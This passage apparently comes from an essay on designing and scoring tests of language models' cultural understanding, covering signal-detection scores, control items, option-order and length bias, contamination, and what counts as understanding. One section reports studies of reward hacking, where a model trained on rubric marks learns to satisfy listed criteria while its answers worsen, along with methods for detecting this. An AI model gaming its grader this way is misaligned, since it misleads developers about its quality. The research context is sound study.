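| Correct overall | 60% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 1.81 |

Model A gets the best score if the test contains only traps. But it also flags a problem in most of the harmless scenes, so a user learns little from its warnings.

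The measure d′ ("d-prime") shows how well a model separates the two types of item. It treats each item as giving the model some amount of evidence of a problem, which varies along a bell curve. d′ is the distance between the average for traps and the average for controls, in standard deviations. If $H$ is the share of traps that the model flags and $F$ is the share of controls, then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

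The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. d′ is about 0.59 for Model A (0.842 − 0.253) and about 1.81 for Model B (0.524 + 1.282). A model that flags both types at the same rate scores 0, no matter how many traps it catches.

These estimates need many items. With 20 traps and 20 controls, the standard error of the difference between Models A and B would be about 0.64, so even this large gap of 1.22 could be due to chance. With 100 of each, the standard error would be about 0.29.

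NormAd-ETI, a set of 2,615 stories about everyday etiquette, shows how hard it is to write good controls. A model has to say whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. For 797 of the stories, "neither" is correct because the designers paired the story with a rule from an unrelated culture, so the rule doesn't apply. Singh, Pathak and colleagues tested seven models on these stories in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026). The models correctly answered "neither" for 47% of them when the prompt included the rule, but for only 5% when it named just a country.

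A flaw in the test partly explains the low figure. Without the rule, a model cannot infer that the rule doesn't apply. A control is fair only if the scene contains enough information to show that there is no problem.

Singh and colleagues then used the answer options to ask models explicitly whether the rule was relevant. When only a country was named, models now recognised 69% of the irrelevant rules, but they also dismissed 59% of the relevant ones. These averages give a d′ of about 0.27, so the models had mostly just become more likely to answer "neither". Reporting only the 69% would have suggested a large improvement.

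The five small models also confused relevance with approval. They were more likely to label a rule as not applicable when someone had broken it. When the prompt included the rule, the average difference was 38 percentage points. The two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't do this. Designers should therefore use separate questions to test whether a custom is relevant and whether the behaviour is acceptable.

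Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for over-attribution more directly in *ScopeBench*. They tested 21 models on 2,348 culture-specific norms and 975 universal ones, such as the ban on torture. When asked to label each norm, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal ones culture-specific. But when the researchers asked about one country at a time, no model linked more than 2% of the universal norms to any country, though some linked up to a third of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country.

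Part of that third may not be error, because each norm was paired with three wrong countries, one from the same region as the right one, and neighbours share customs. The paper gives the example of the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, which Japanese diners also follow. If Japan were one of the wrong countries, a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The reversal between formats is still a good reason to test for over-attribution in more than one way.

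Su and Cardie's results also need to be checked against control items. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of their models recognised ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time, but did noticeably worse on unambiguous ones. Some of their apparent hidden awareness of ambiguity may therefore be a tendency to call questions ambiguous.

Models can make unwarranted cultural assumptions about the user as well as about the scene. Miao and colleagues asked models where a user was from when the conversation gave no clues. The larger Qwen model named the United States 94% of the time, while a smaller version declined to guess. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting answers to a user's presumed culture can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. A useful control is to change only the user's name in a question where culture is irrelevant,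 such as how to reset a phone. If the advice changes when the user is called Lin, the model is stereotyping.

### Option order and answer length

If the key is option A in 40% of the items, a model that always picks A scores 40%. A designer can remove this advantage by presenting each item several times, with the key in a different position each time, and giving credit only if the model picks it every time. With four options in four orders, a model that always picks A would score zero, and one that guesses at random would earn credit on about 0.4% of the items.

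*A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) varied the order of the options and the wording of the question. Option order also affected some models' scores in CAB-Igbo.

Shuffling each item's options only once is less informative, because it can't show whether a model's answer would change in a different order. *ScopeBench* orders the four countries using a calculation based on each norm's identification number, which spreads the right country across the positions but gives each norm only one order. The option for universal norms always comes fifth, so a model that tends to avoid later options would seem to treat universal norms as local customs.

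An option's length can give away the answer when writers add qualifications to the right option to make it defensible. To check for this, a designer can score a program that always chooses the longest option. If the program does better than random guessing, the options need editing.

When answers are free text, a grader may mistake length for quality. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) includes instructions for an automated judge not to reward length, number of examples, headings or confident wording, and not to penalise an adequate short answer. But the judge may not follow them, and recent measurements of how length affects marks for cultural advice are hard to find. A designer can measure the effect by adding a few empty sentences to a sample of replies and grading them again. The marks should stay the same or fall, because Ximena has only a moment to speak.

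### Published questions and known rubrics

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but it also lets the questions enter the training data of later models. Kim and Lee, for example, released Nunchi-Bench publicly. A model that has seen a good answer to the seaweed soup question might repeat it without being able to handle a similar scene.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) compared models' normal scores with their scores on three prompts designed to reveal memorisation. One such prompt leaves the options blank and asks for the letter of the right answer. A model that does much better than chance has probably seen the test, unless the right letters follow a pattern. But a model that does no better than chance can still have learned from the questions. There are few recent studies of contamination in cultural tests, so it is hard to say how much contamination has raised scores.

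Comparing a model's scores on published and unseen questions is more reliable. A designer can keep some questions private, or write new ones after the model's training has ended, and have people confirm that they are as hard as the published ones. If the model scores 90% on the published questions and 75% on the unseen ones, memorisation is a likely reason. The designer can also change one detail of a question so that the right answer changes. A model that has memorised the warning about seaweed soup will still give it when the roommate's exam was yesterday.

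Developers can also train a model by using its rubric marks as a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained this way did better than the original when judges applied the rubric, but worse when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. A model can gain points by meeting the listed criteria while its answers become less accurate, relevant or concise. Using stronger judges to apply the rubric reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the rubric was incomplete.

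In the festival scene, a model might learn that it earns points by explaining the gift, allowing for Lin's view and offering to put the skull away. It could then include all three in every reply, making Ximena sound scripted. No criterion would penalise this unless the rubric's writers had foreseen it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to detect part of the problem during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers track the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the original judge marks as met. This catches a model that has learned to satisfy one judge, but both judges use the same rubric, so both can miss what it omits.

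The method is named for how it leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains on a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. For a cultural test, the best additional check is to show the trained model's replies to people from Oaxaca and Chengdu who haven't seen the rubric, and ask which they would want to hear.

### What would count as understanding?

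Suppose a model passed all these checks. People would still disagree about whether it understood the cultures involved.

One view is that reliable, suitable behaviour in new cases is enough to count as understanding. We usually judge people this way. If a colleague from abroad keeps handling unfamiliar situations well, we say she understands the local customs, without asking what goes on in her mind. On this view, requiring more of a model is a double standard.

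*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) gives this view some support. It compared the errors of models and individual people on the same scenarios and found that the models were more accurate. But individuals differ from the average of their society, so a system that has learned the average can predict it more accurately than most of them without being better at dealing with any one person. Models also do less well on differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that four models, including GPT-5, underestimated those differences compared with surveys of people.

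The opposing view is that understanding a culture requires taking part in it. If people make culture by interacting, as Zhou and colleagues argue, much of what they learn may never get written down. For example, someone who has attended family funerals knows how long to stay and when a joke would be welcome. In *JuICE*, native speakers found errors that automated judges missed, which supports a modest form of this view.

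People can understand customs they have never practised. A historian may understand the burial rites of a vanished society better than many of its members did. Participation may be a very good way to learn but not a necessary one, in which case a model could learn the same things by other means.

Guo and colleagues suggest a standard between these views, in which a model must explain both what people do and why. This standard is easier to test than participation, but it would exclude many locals. A grandmother may know how to treat every guest but be unable to explain the customs she follows, and some people in Zhao and colleagues' study didn't know what symbols in their own country's art meant.

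One result that would bear on the dispute is whether a model's knowledge survives a false claim. In Indonesia, people generally don't open a gift as soon as they receive it, and a resident would be unlikely to change her mind about that just because someone told her the opposite. *The Culture Within* reports that when prompts stated the opposite of such norms, the three models chose the documented behaviour only 29% to 44% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

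Blocking the false sentence inside two of the models brought back about as many suitable answers as when the prompt had never included it, so the models hadn't lost the knowledge. After further training on false norms, all three gave suitable answers 85% to 93% of the time, even for countries left out of that training. They also remained almost as good at following true norms, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore the prompt. This favours the behavioural view, since training reduced the weakness. The evidence would be stronger if the models also resisted false claims from a persuasive user over a long conversation.

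Researchers could also compare models with well-read outsiders by asking people who have studied Indonesia for years but never lived there to find the errors in JuICE's Indonesian stories. If these people did as well as residents, participation in the culture wouldn't be necessary for that skill, and the models' failures would need another explanation. If they missed the same errors as the models, that would suggest that some knowledge is hard to get without living in a place.

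Neither result would settle the question for someone who defines "understanding" as taking part in a culture. By that definition, a model that always found the right words for Lin still wouldn't understand why they comforted her.
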